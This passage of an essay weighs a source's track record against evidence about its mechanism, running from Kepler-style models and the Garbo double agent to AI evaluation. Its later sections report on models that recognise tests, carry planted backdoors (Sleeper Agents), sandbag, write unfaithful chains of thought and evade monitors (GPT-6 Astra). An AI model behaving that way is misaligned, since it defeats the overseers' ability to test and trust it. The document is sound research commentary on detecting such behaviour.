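In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced one of the causes to the way the model received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bands and given each band its own code. The codes started out random, so those of neighbouring bands were no more alike than those of distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues examined the codes, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The model therefore had poor information about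 how far apart two positions were, which would make it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

They built new models that received positions as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the training data to make the models robust to their own errors. These models still didn't use Newton's law when given a hundred earlier positions. Their internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse very accurately, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less accurately, at about 0.9. The models seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and predicting that it would continue along that ellipse, as Kepler would have.

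The researchers then let the model see only two positions, the current one and the one before. That isn't enough to fit an ellipse, but it is enough for Newton's laws. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short interval, then

next r ≈ 2 × current r − previous r + a × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun. The results were now the other way round. The internal values for the force had an R² of about 0.999, and those for the shape of the ellipse were down to about 0.9.

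The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions. Measurement errors affect a curve fitted to a hundred points less than they affect a calculation from two, where any error carries over into the next step. So anyone choosing between the models by their track records would have picked the one without Newton's law, which would have been the right choice for familiar orbits.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice would be wrong for orbits unlike those in the training data, but they didn't test this. It probably depends on what changes. If a second star came near, both models would go wrong, because both were trained only on orbits around a single sun. If a collision knocked the planet into a new orbit, the model that takes two positions as input should follow the new path within two steps. At that point the other model's input would still include nearly a hundred positions from the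 old ellipse, and it would have to fit one curve to the old and new positions together.

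## Sources with a reason to be right until it matters

Clever Hans answered wrongly whenever his questioner didn't know the answer, whether or not anything depended on his reply, but a person who wants to mislead you can choose when to be wrong. Suppose the man beside your car turns out to have no blindfold and excellent eyesight, but his brother is taking bets on the colour of the next car. He might describe a hundred cars truthfully so that you will bet your savings on what he says about the next one.

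### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this situation mathematically. A sender knows some facts, and a receiver has to rely on him in a series of decisions without knowing his motives. He may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who gains when she loses. A friend always tells her the truth. After each decision she finds out whether the sender told the truth, and once she catches him in a lie she stops believing him. So an enemy has to consider whether each lie is worth more than the lies he could tell later if he kept her trust.

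Suppose an adviser will report to a client on ten matters, nine worth £1,000 each and the last worth £100,000. If she believes a true report, she gains what the matter is worth and her enemy loses the same amount. If she believes a false one, she loses that amount and her enemy gains it. If she ignores the report, nobody gains or loses anything. An adviser who is her enemy can make £1,000 by lying about the first matter, but he then has no more influence. If he instead tells the truth nine times and lies about the tenth matter, he loses £9,000 and then makes £100,000, for a net gain of £91,000.

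If all ten matters were worth £1,000 each, waiting until the last to lie would leave him £8,000 worse off, so he would do better to lie at once. An enemy like this builds a reputation only if he expects a decision large enough to repay the cost of building it. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), a paper on credibility in politics, describes such partnerships as lasting until someone exploits their reputation for gain.

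If the client thinks the adviser is probably an enemy, and knows that an enemy would lie about the tenth matter, she can do the opposite of what he recommends. So an enemy with such a suspicious client has to tell the truth sometimes, unpredictably, even when the stakes are high. But if she thinks he is probably a friend, she does best to believe him, and an enemy can rely on that.

### A record that leaves the odds unchanged

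Suppose the client thinks that 95 advisers in 100 are friends, so the odds that hers is a friend are 19 to 1. He then reports truthfully on nine small matters. A friend was certain to do that, and so was an enemy who was waiting for the tenth. To get the new odds, she multiplies the old ones by the probability of the record if he is a friend, divided by its probability if he is an enemy:

19 × (1 ÷ 1) = 19

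The odds are still 19 to 1, and would be the same after 30,000 truthful reports. She can be sure that his next report on a small matter will be true, but only 95% sure of his report on the large one. After 300 faultless answers, the rule of three would put his error rate below about 1%. That is correct for small matters, but the risk on the large one is 5% by the client's own figures.

A real enemy may be impatient or misjudge which matter is the large one. The table shows how much difference this makes if he has a small, constant chance of lying about each small matter.

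| Enemy's chance of lying about each small matter | Odds of a friend after 100 true reports | Odds of a friend after 300 true reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 21 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| 2% | 143 to 1 | about 8,100 to 1 |

A long record of being right is good evidence that an informant isn't a careless enemy, but almost no evidence that he isn't a patient one. To decide how much weight to give the record, the client needs to know how an enemy in his position would have behaved, which she can't learn from the record itself.

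Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may have found a way to listen to a target's messages. If he acts boldly on what he hears, he gives himself away. Each round in which he does nothing makes the target less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes acting more tempting for a spy who is listening. In their model he acts at unpredictable times, like the enemies in the lower rows of the table. The target is therefore right to grow less suspicious, but many quiet rounds don't show that nobody is listening.

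Sobel's enemy can deceive the client only once, because she always discovers the lie and can tell it wasn't a mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended his model to senders whose own information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty, and a dishonest guru can manipulate prices repeatedly, in their words, "without ever being fully found out".

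Suppose an honest guru is right in 80% of his share-price forecasts. A dishonest one has equally good information but deliberately reverses one forecast in ten, so he is right 74% of the time. Each wrong forecast multiplies the odds that a guru is dishonest by only 1.3, and it would typically take about 300 forecasts to reach odds of 20 to 1 that he is honest or that he is dishonest. If the dishonest guru saves the reversed forecasts for the days when his followers stake the most money on his advice, they could lose a great deal long before then.

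### Garbo

MI5, the British security service, built a record like this during the Second World War. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, had gone to German intelligence in Madrid and offered to spy for them in England. From 1942 the British ran him as a double agent under the name Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each.

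Shortly before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, one of Garbo's imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde painted in Mediterranean camouflage. This was true, and the postmark showed that Garbo had sent the letter well before the landings. But MI5 had timed it to arrive too late for the Germans to use. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports were "magnificent".

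MI5 planned something similar for the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three that morning, a few hours before the landings on the beaches began. He planned to report then that soldiers in a camp at Southampton were receiving their embarkation kit, including vomit bags. The German radio operator missed the appointment. When German intelligence realised what the message would have told them, they thought even more highly of Garbo, who complained bitterly about their negligence.

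Three days later, Garbo told them that Normandy was a diversion. He said that an army group under General Patton was still in south-east England, waiting to attack the Pas de Calais. The army group and its 11 divisions were also invented. The Germans believed him and kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais through July and August. When General Rommel proposed moving his divisions from there to Normandy, Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled him.

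Sobel's enemy has to help the receiver to build his reputation, because the truths he tells are useful. MI5 gave the Germans very little help, because they couldn't use the most impressive truths. A German officer might have noticed this by asking how much each accurate report would have harmed the Allies if he had acted on it. The letter about the convoy would have done little harm because it arrived too late. If half of a genuine spy's important letters would arrive too late, and all of a double agent's would, the delay doubled the odds that Garbo was a double agent. That is weak evidence, and when the next important message went astray, the Germans' own operator was at fault.

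They also had some evidence about how Garbo got his information, but such evidence is of little use to someone who doesn't know enough to recognise it. In 1941 he was writing his reports in Lisbon with the help of a guidebook to England, and had never visited Britain. He told the Germans in a letter that he had met men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine". Anyone who knew Glasgow would have doubted that he had been there, but apparently nobody who read the letter did.

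By the end of July the Allies had not attacked Calais, yet on the 29th the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. In Sobel's model they would have stopped believing him. But generals change their plans, so an honest spy could also have reported an attack that never came. Benabou and Laroque describe this difficulty. Garbo's report also agreed with what Hitler already thought, and people tend to trust a source more when it tells them what they expect. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK files reveal how greatest wartime double agent tricked Nazis*, the Germans never discovered the deception.

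### When an AI model can recognise a test

An AI company tests a model before releasing it, and customers then use it for real work. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it could do well in every test and still behave differently afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out what tests can show about such a model if the testers see only its inputs and outputs. His result rests on three assumptions:

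1. The testers observe the model in a finite set of interactions.
2. The possibilities they must consider include models whose behaviour depends on some signal that goes with being in a test.
3. At least two of these possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, the testers can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two models they have. Both models respond to every test with the same probabilities, so any set of results is equally likely from either, and a rule that uses only those results can do no better than guessing. The client had the same difficulty with her adviser, since a friend and a patient enemy would both have given her nine true reports.

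The theorem's conclusion comes almost entirely from the third assumption, which is that the two models differ only in conditions nobody has tested. The second assumption explains why more testing may not help. If a model behaves well whenever it detects the signal, and every new test contains the signal, then testers learn nothing about how it behaves without the signal, however many tests they run. Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem isn't a universal impossibility result, and that good behaviour in tests doesn't imply deception.

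He illustrates it with a simulation in which a program must cross a ten-by-ten grid without falling into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In real use they are there only half the time, though the lava is just as dangerous. One program avoids lava in all conditions. Another takes a safe path when there are plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when there aren't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first program failed nine times and the second failed eight times. In real use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48%.

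Nobody would say the second program is trying to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro also describes a third, which uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them, much as Hans needed to see his questioner. His theorem covers both programs, because tests with guardrails can't distinguish either from the safe one. Whether a source is trying to mislead matters more to someone deciding what to do next. Removing the guardrails from a few tests would expose both programs, but a source that is trying to mislead may look for another sign that it is being tested.

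### Models trained to switch

Researchers have built language models that behave like the second program. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. The models are now several generations old, but the experiment showed that a model can keep a planted fault through training meant to correct it, while giving good answers whenever the trigger is absent.

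Santos-Grueiro ran a simpler experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to give one harmless label when its instructions described it as being evaluated and another when they described it as being in use. The labels stood for two ways of behaving. On new questions with the same instructions, the model gave the intended label every time.

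When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In two-thirds of the cases it gave neither label, and it gave the label for real use only once in 1,440 attempts. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that good behaviour in one kind of test is a poor guide to behaviour in slightly different conditions. The result also shows that this switch was fragile. An auditor who tried a few different wordings would soon have seen that the model's answers depended on them.

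He also uses the model to answer people who expect training to favour simpler behaviour, and so to produce few models with a hidden switch. He points out that ordinary training methods easily produced one. But he rewarded the model for switching, so the result shows that such models are possible and easy to make, but is little evidence of how often they arise when nobody is trying to make one.

Some evidence comes from a model that nobody had trained to switch. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, says that the model sometimes remarked during tests for misconduct that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers identified and suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended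 on recognising the test.

A finding like that doesn't make the model an enemy in Sobel's sense. People also behave better when they notice a camera, and most of them aren't planning a crime. Interfering with a model's internal activity can make it behave badly for unrelated reasons, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of arbitrary changes of the same size. But anyone using the test results to predict how the model will behave at work should expect it to behave somewhat worse than it did in the tests.

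### What evidence from inside could add

Two models that give the same answers may still compute them differently, so Santos-Grueiro considers testers who can also record a model's internal states. These testers could tell a safe model from one with a hidden switch if some internal state was more likely in one than in the other during the same test.

Suppose a test of a model's internals, like the dealer's test of valuers, flags 80% of models with a hidden aim and 10% of models without one. If 5% of models have such an aim, a flag raises the probability to about 30%. A thousand more good answers wouldn't change that probability if a model with a hidden aim would give them too. So even a mediocre internal test can provide evidence that no record made in recognisable tests could, though how much depends on the internal test's error rates.

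The condition is hard to use because any two models trained differently will differ internally in many ways, most of them meaningless, and testers have to know which differences accompany a hidden switch. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that present methods may be too weak for firm guarantees, but concludes that studying a model's internals is a necessary part of the solution. His theorem doesn't quite establish that, because it assumes that the models behave identically in every test. Testers could also escape its conclusion by finding tests in which the models behave differently.

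*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an attempt to find such models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which a model might do to seem less capable. A red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged on certain tasks. A blue team of the same size had to find those models without knowing how the red team had trained each one. It used a range of techniques, most of which it had developed beforehand.

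To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident about any innocent one. A referee also scored the clarity of its evidence, and every accusation needed at least four out of seven. These rules stopped the blue team from winning by accusing every model. The team couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Further training on even a single correct example brought the sandbagging models up to their full ability, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

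The blue team knew that some of the models might be sandbagging and what sandbagging would consist of, while an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. But the red team was trying to defeat the blue team's techniques, and a fault that arises by accident in training may be much easier to detect.

### How likely is an enemy?

If a record leaves the odds unchanged, our trust in the source should depend on the odds we started with. The client's adviser had a 95% chance of being a friend, and his record did not lower that. If only one adviser in 10,000 were an enemy, she could be 99.99% sure of his report on the large matter too. Most people who give us directions or mend our cars have no plan to betray us later, and it would be silly to treat each correct answer as a sign of cunning.

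Most AI systems have no aim that deceiving their users would serve, so a long run of right answers from a translation program is good evidence that it can translate. The worry that a system is reliable only until it matters is more serious if the system pursues goals over many steps and can recognise a test. Even then, putting the probability of a hidden aim at 5% instead of 0.01% requires a reason, such as how developers trained the system, what similar systems have done, or what researchers find inside it. With a human adviser, a client would look for such a reason in the adviser's interests, as a patient does when she asks who paid for a specialist's research.

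The larger the loss from a mistake, the smaller the probability needs to be, as with the art dealer. A 5% chance that the adviser is an enemy is acceptable if a mistake loses nine times what a right answer gains, but not if it loses 99 times as much. AI can also do more harm because the same model may be answering millions of people at once. If 5% of human advisers are enemies, about 5% of clients lose their money, whereas if one widely used model has a 5% chance of a hidden aim, there is a 5% chance that it misleads all its users.

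### Tests that the source can't recognise

The client can also make the record more informative by mixing in some questions that seem important but whose answers she already knows. An enemy who can't tell these tests from real questions has to lie on both or on neither. If he recognises each test 90% of the time, and lies whenever he doesn't, he has about a 12% chance of passing 20 of them. If her adviser passes all 20, the odds that he is a friend rise from 19 to 1 to about 156 to 1. If an enemy would recognise each test only half the time, the odds rise to about 20 million to 1.

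This calculation assumes that he has a separate chance of recognising each test. If she writes all 20 in the same style, an enemy who recognises one will probably recognise the rest, and she will learn little more from all 20 than from one. So she should vary the tests and not announce when they are coming.

Santos-Grueiro gives a general limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. Let V be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Let I be the amount of information that the model's observations give about which situation it is in, when both are equally likely. Then

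V ≤ √(2I)

If the observations give no information about whether the model is in a test, I is zero, and the model must behave the same way on average in tests and in real use. A closely related limit is easier to apply. If the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell tests from real use with accuracy a, then V is at most 2a − 1. At 55% accuracy, for example, no behaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in real use than in tests.

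A ten-point limit is useful for ordinary mistakes but too loose for disasters. A model that never caused a disaster in tests could still cause one in up to 10% of real cases and stay within the limit. To bring that below one in a thousand, the tests would have to be so realistic that even the best guesser could tell them from real work no more than 50.05% of the time. The limit also covers only what a model could do, and most models that could tell a test from real work would have no reason to behave differently.

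Another precaution is to avoid letting any one answer matter too much. When all ten of the adviser's reports were worth £1,000, an enemy gained nothing by waiting and did best to lie in the first report. That lie cost the client little and exposed the enemy. A company can sometimes do the same by splitting a large decision into smaller ones and checking the result of each before going on. The German generals could not do this in June 1944, because they had to decide where to keep their divisions before they could find out whether Garbo was right.

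## How reliable is the evidence about the mechanism?

Examining a source's mechanism can reveal a fault that its track record doesn't show, but the examiner may misread the mechanism. The art dealer's eye-tracking test flagged 80% of the valuers who judged by the frame, but also 10% of the sound ones. A flag is weak evidence of a fault if the test also flags many sound valuers, even if it catches most of the faulty ones.

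The likelihood ratio is how often a test flags faulty sources divided by how often it flags sound ones. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by this ratio, which is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8, for the dealer's test. The dealer started with odds of 1 to 9 that Nora relied on frames, and the flag raised them to 8 to 9, a probability of 0.47.

The table shows how much depends on the false-positive rate. In every row, the test catches 80% of the valuers who rely on frames.

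| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of a fault after a flag | Next answer right, reframed painting, after a flag | Probability of a fault if the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

A test's detection rate alone doesn't show whether the test is useful. The test in the bottom row catches 80% of valuers who rely on frames, but it flags sound valuers just as often, so the dealer would learn nothing from it. The test with a 40% false-positive rate is nearly as bad, but it could still change his decision. At his original stakes, he needed Nora to be right with probability 0.9. Her record alone gave only 0.92 for a reframed painting, so a flag from this test would take her below the threshold.

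Suppose the dealer doesn't know the false-positive rate and thinks 1% and 40% equally likely. After a flag, his probability should be 0.30. This is lower than 0.54, the midpoint between the 0.90 he would reach if he knew the rate was 1% and the 0.18 he would reach if he knew it was 40%. The worse test raises far more flags, so once he has seen one, the chance that he has the worse test is about five in six.

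Measuring the two rates requires sources whose methods are already known. The dealer would struggle to find enough such valuers, but AI researchers can build both faulty and sound sources for the purpose.

### Untrained networks

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scan measures thousands of places, and some will appear to respond by chance. If a test wrongly detects a response in 5% of places where nothing is happening, it will flag about 500 out of 10,000 such places. The researchers left out the usual correction for this to show what happens without it.

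*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some parts of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was favourable. A probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a model's activity, also told favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance.

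Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations, but the probe is a harder problem because its success needn't be luck. Even a random network turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "delightful". The network only passes on information that was already in the sentence. A probe that works on a trained model may therefore show only that some information is present, not that the model uses it. Likewise, the dealer's eye-tracker shows that Nora looks at frames, but not that she judges by them.

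*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation of a model as a statistical estimate and repeating the analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. Suppose researchers run it on 20 randomised copies of the model, and the trained model gives a stronger result than all of them. If training had made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Researchers can use less computation by randomising only one part of the network or shuffling the labels. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and which rival explanations they haven't ruled out.

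Without such a comparison, high scores can mean very little. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, split a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Another language model can write a description of each pattern, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts when the pattern appears. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, these scores were similar for trained and randomly initialised models.

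### Planted faults and interventions

Testing a tool on untrained networks shows how often it finds something where there is nothing to find. The dealer needs a slightly different figure, the share of sound valuers that his test flags. He can't get it by testing people who have never seen a painting, because they aren't sound valuers. Similarly, a language model that never deceives its users has still learned from novels full of liars. A probe for deception might respond whenever the model summarises such a novel, and researchers who had tested the probe only on untrained networks wouldn't know.

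So they also need trained models, some with a planted fault and some without. By the rule of three, a tool must examine 300 sound models without a false alarm to give 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. With 30 models, that limit rises to about 10%. In the dealer's case, a flag has a 0.90 chance of being correct if the rate is 1%, but only 0.47 if it is 10%. Few laboratories would train 300 large models for this test. They could make 300 slight variations on one model instead, but those might count as little more than a single trial.

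The planted faults also have to resemble the ones that matter. A program that recognises wolves by the snow around them has an unusually obvious fault. At the other extreme, the team that failed to identify the sandbagging models was working against people who were trying to hide them. A detection rate from either kind of test may not apply to faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Researchers can also check an explanation by intervening in the model and seeing whether its answers change as the explanation predicts. They did this with the taxi model by swapping the internal patterns that represent intersections. A correct prediction is much better evidence than a probe's success, since it shows that the pattern can affect the answer.

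Evidence from interventions can still mislead. Large networks often have backups, so switching off a component may change nothing even if it was contributing, just as a room with two lamps may stay bright enough to read in when one is switched off. Several incompatible explanations can therefore pass the same test. An intervention can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats rival explanations as a deeper problem than chance, because collecting more data of the same kind won't rule them out. Researchers have to find an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on a horse.

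### Asking the source

Asking a source how it reached its answer takes much less work, but the explanation can be badly wrong even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what happened inside a Claude model when it added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate total, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

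The model presumably learned to explain addition from human-written text, and learned to do addition separately during training. Its false account is no reason to doubt its answer of 95. Ramanujan and the nurses on the newborn ward couldn't describe their methods well either, and they were usually right. But anyone who used the account to predict which sums the model would get wrong would be studying a method the model doesn't use.

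A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, looks more promising than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use what it has written. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

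Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

The difference affects how much you can infer from finding nothing wrong in a chain of thought. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model took its answer from a leaked answer sheet, and that its chain of thought would never mention the sheet if the model hadn't used it. If the chain of thought mentions the sheet in 25% of the cases where the model used it, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 7.7%. If the rate is 89.9%, the probability falls to 1.1%.

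Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this is true more widely, a source with an excellent record will be harder to investigate, because it will rarely acknowledge helpful hints that could explain the record.

These rates depend on how researchers decide whether a chain of thought has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the results of two methods matched hardly more often than chance. If two models were scored by different methods, a small difference between them could come from the methods rather than the models. The basic finding is more reliable, because the researchers planted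 the hints themselves and could see the answers change.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A student might look up an answer in the back of the book, then work through the problem to check it. If he writes down only the working, his account is incomplete, but the working may be genuine and may be why he kept the answer. It could help a teacher judge whether he can do such problems, but she couldn't rely on it to find out whether he had looked up the answer.

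### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Even a careful measurement of how much a chain of thought reveals can go out of date when a company releases its next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's safety report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

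These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it hides without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That is plausible, since a model that needs to write down its steps to solve a hard problem can't leave them out as easily.

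OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on how much the monitor catches as well as on how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. A fall in flags is therefore less reassuring when the monitor has also become less sensitive. The real drop in detection on ordinary tasks may be much smaller than in this example, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved.

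Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' worries about looped transformers. These models pass their internal activity through the same layers several times, which lets them do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

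### When a self-report counts as evidence

With hints and sums, researchers can compare a model's account of itself with something they can check. Often they have nothing to compare it with, for example when a model says it is or isn't conscious. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions for admitting such a statement as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the machine that produced it (the Reference Condition), and it must depend on the state it reports (the Causation Condition). Human speakers normally meet both conditions, so listeners seldom have to ask whether they do.

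Šekrst examined two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, to find out where models' statements about themselves come from. The developers of both had published versions from different stages of training. She collected about 90,000 passages from the models and searched their training data. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge collections of text used in early training, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers had chosen for later training.

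The models' self-descriptions also changed with the wording of the request. When asked to write its own diary, one trained model described an ordinary human day. The strongest influence Šekrst measured was the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. When she removed it, the models largely stopped describing themselves as AI and went back to writing as they had before the later training.

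She concludes that no model she studied met both conditions, and that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to it. In terms of the table, both have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a model trained to deny being conscious will do so whether or not it is. The largest model she tested had 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. So we can't tell from her figures how a leading model would do, although the conditions apply to any model.

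The same conditions are useful for assessing more ordinary self-reports. When the Claude model described carrying the 1, its answer was at least meant to be about itself, but the answer failed the Causation Condition because the model had not carried the 1.

Petruzella thinks it is inconsistent to believe AI systems about the Battle of Hastings but not about their inner states, and also points out that people don't dismiss all reports of inner states. Researchers study a model's statement that it is uncertain, because it helps them judge the answer, but ignore its statement that it finds a problem interesting. Petruzella finds this boundary suspiciously convenient, because the statements people ignore are the ones that might give them moral obligations to the model.

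A less suspicious explanation for much of the boundary is that only some claims can be checked. You can look up the date of the battle. You can also check whether the answers a model marked as uncertain were wrong more often, so its reports of uncertainty can have a track record. But nobody knows how to check whether a model finds a problem interesting. Petruzella accepts that factual and inner-state testimony differ, though he thinks the difference is less decisive than it first appears. For a listener who depends on track records, that difference is a good reason to treat the two kinds of testimony differently.

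Petruzella and Šekrst largely agree that this isn't a reason to believe the denials. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in which a model's answer is suspect whether it was trained to claim consciousness, deny it or express uncertainty. He asks only that people assess a model's reports about itself by the same procedures they use for other testimony, not that they believe them. Someone who did so would have to set aside many of these reports as uninformative, including the reassuring ones.

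### When the test finds nothing

A flag and a clean reading from the same test can differ greatly in how much they tell you. If a test catches a share d of faulty sources and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by d/f, and a clean reading multiplies them by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose a test catches 30% of models with a hidden aim and wrongly flags 3% of the others, and you think a model has a 10% chance of having such an aim. A flag raises this to about 53%. A clean result lowers it only to about 7%, because the test misses most models with a hidden aim. Reducing false alarms wouldn't make a clean result much more informative, since a clean result from a test that catches 30% of these models can never cut the odds by more than 30%.

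Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He was responding to the view, which he once held, that a deceptive model could fake its answers but not its internal workings, so the way to be sure of a model is to look inside it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently written in an essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make the stronger claim he was responding to.

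Nanda claims that interpretability alone won't establish with high reliability that a model is not deceptive. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct account of what happens inside a model to check their findings against. Models also seem to contain many small, untidy rules of thumb alongside their more orderly parts. A researcher who looks for a mechanism of deception and finds none may have overlooked it, and Nanda doubts that anyone could explain enough of a model to rule this out. He adds that an advanced model might learn to arrange its internal activity in ways the tools can't read.

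A commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain.

A third commenter pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and in unfamiliar conditions, though he thought they might do so on a well-studied model in a well-studied area. His doubt about the probes is like the dealer's doubt about Nora and reframed paintings.

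Nanda's standard is demanding because he is thinking of systems far more intelligent than people, where a single failure could be catastrophic. A test that misses one fault in five falls well short of that standard, but the dealer still found one quite useful. Nanda also thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. A probe takes very little computation, so a company could run one on every answer and save a slower check for the answers it flags.

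Several imperfect tests together can also give stronger evidence than one. If five tests like the one above each had an independent chance of catching a hidden aim, and all five found nothing, the probability that the model had one would fall from 10% to about 2%. About 14% of sound models would set off at least one of the five. But if all five tests missed the same models, the last four would add nothing. Tests of a model's internals and tests of its answers are likely to miss different faults, which is a reason to use both even if neither is very good.

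In December 2025 Nanda described a change of direction along these lines in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now preferred work whose value it could measure on practical tasks with existing models. One of his examples was the research on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, in which suppressing a pattern of internal activity had worked better than more complicated methods. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

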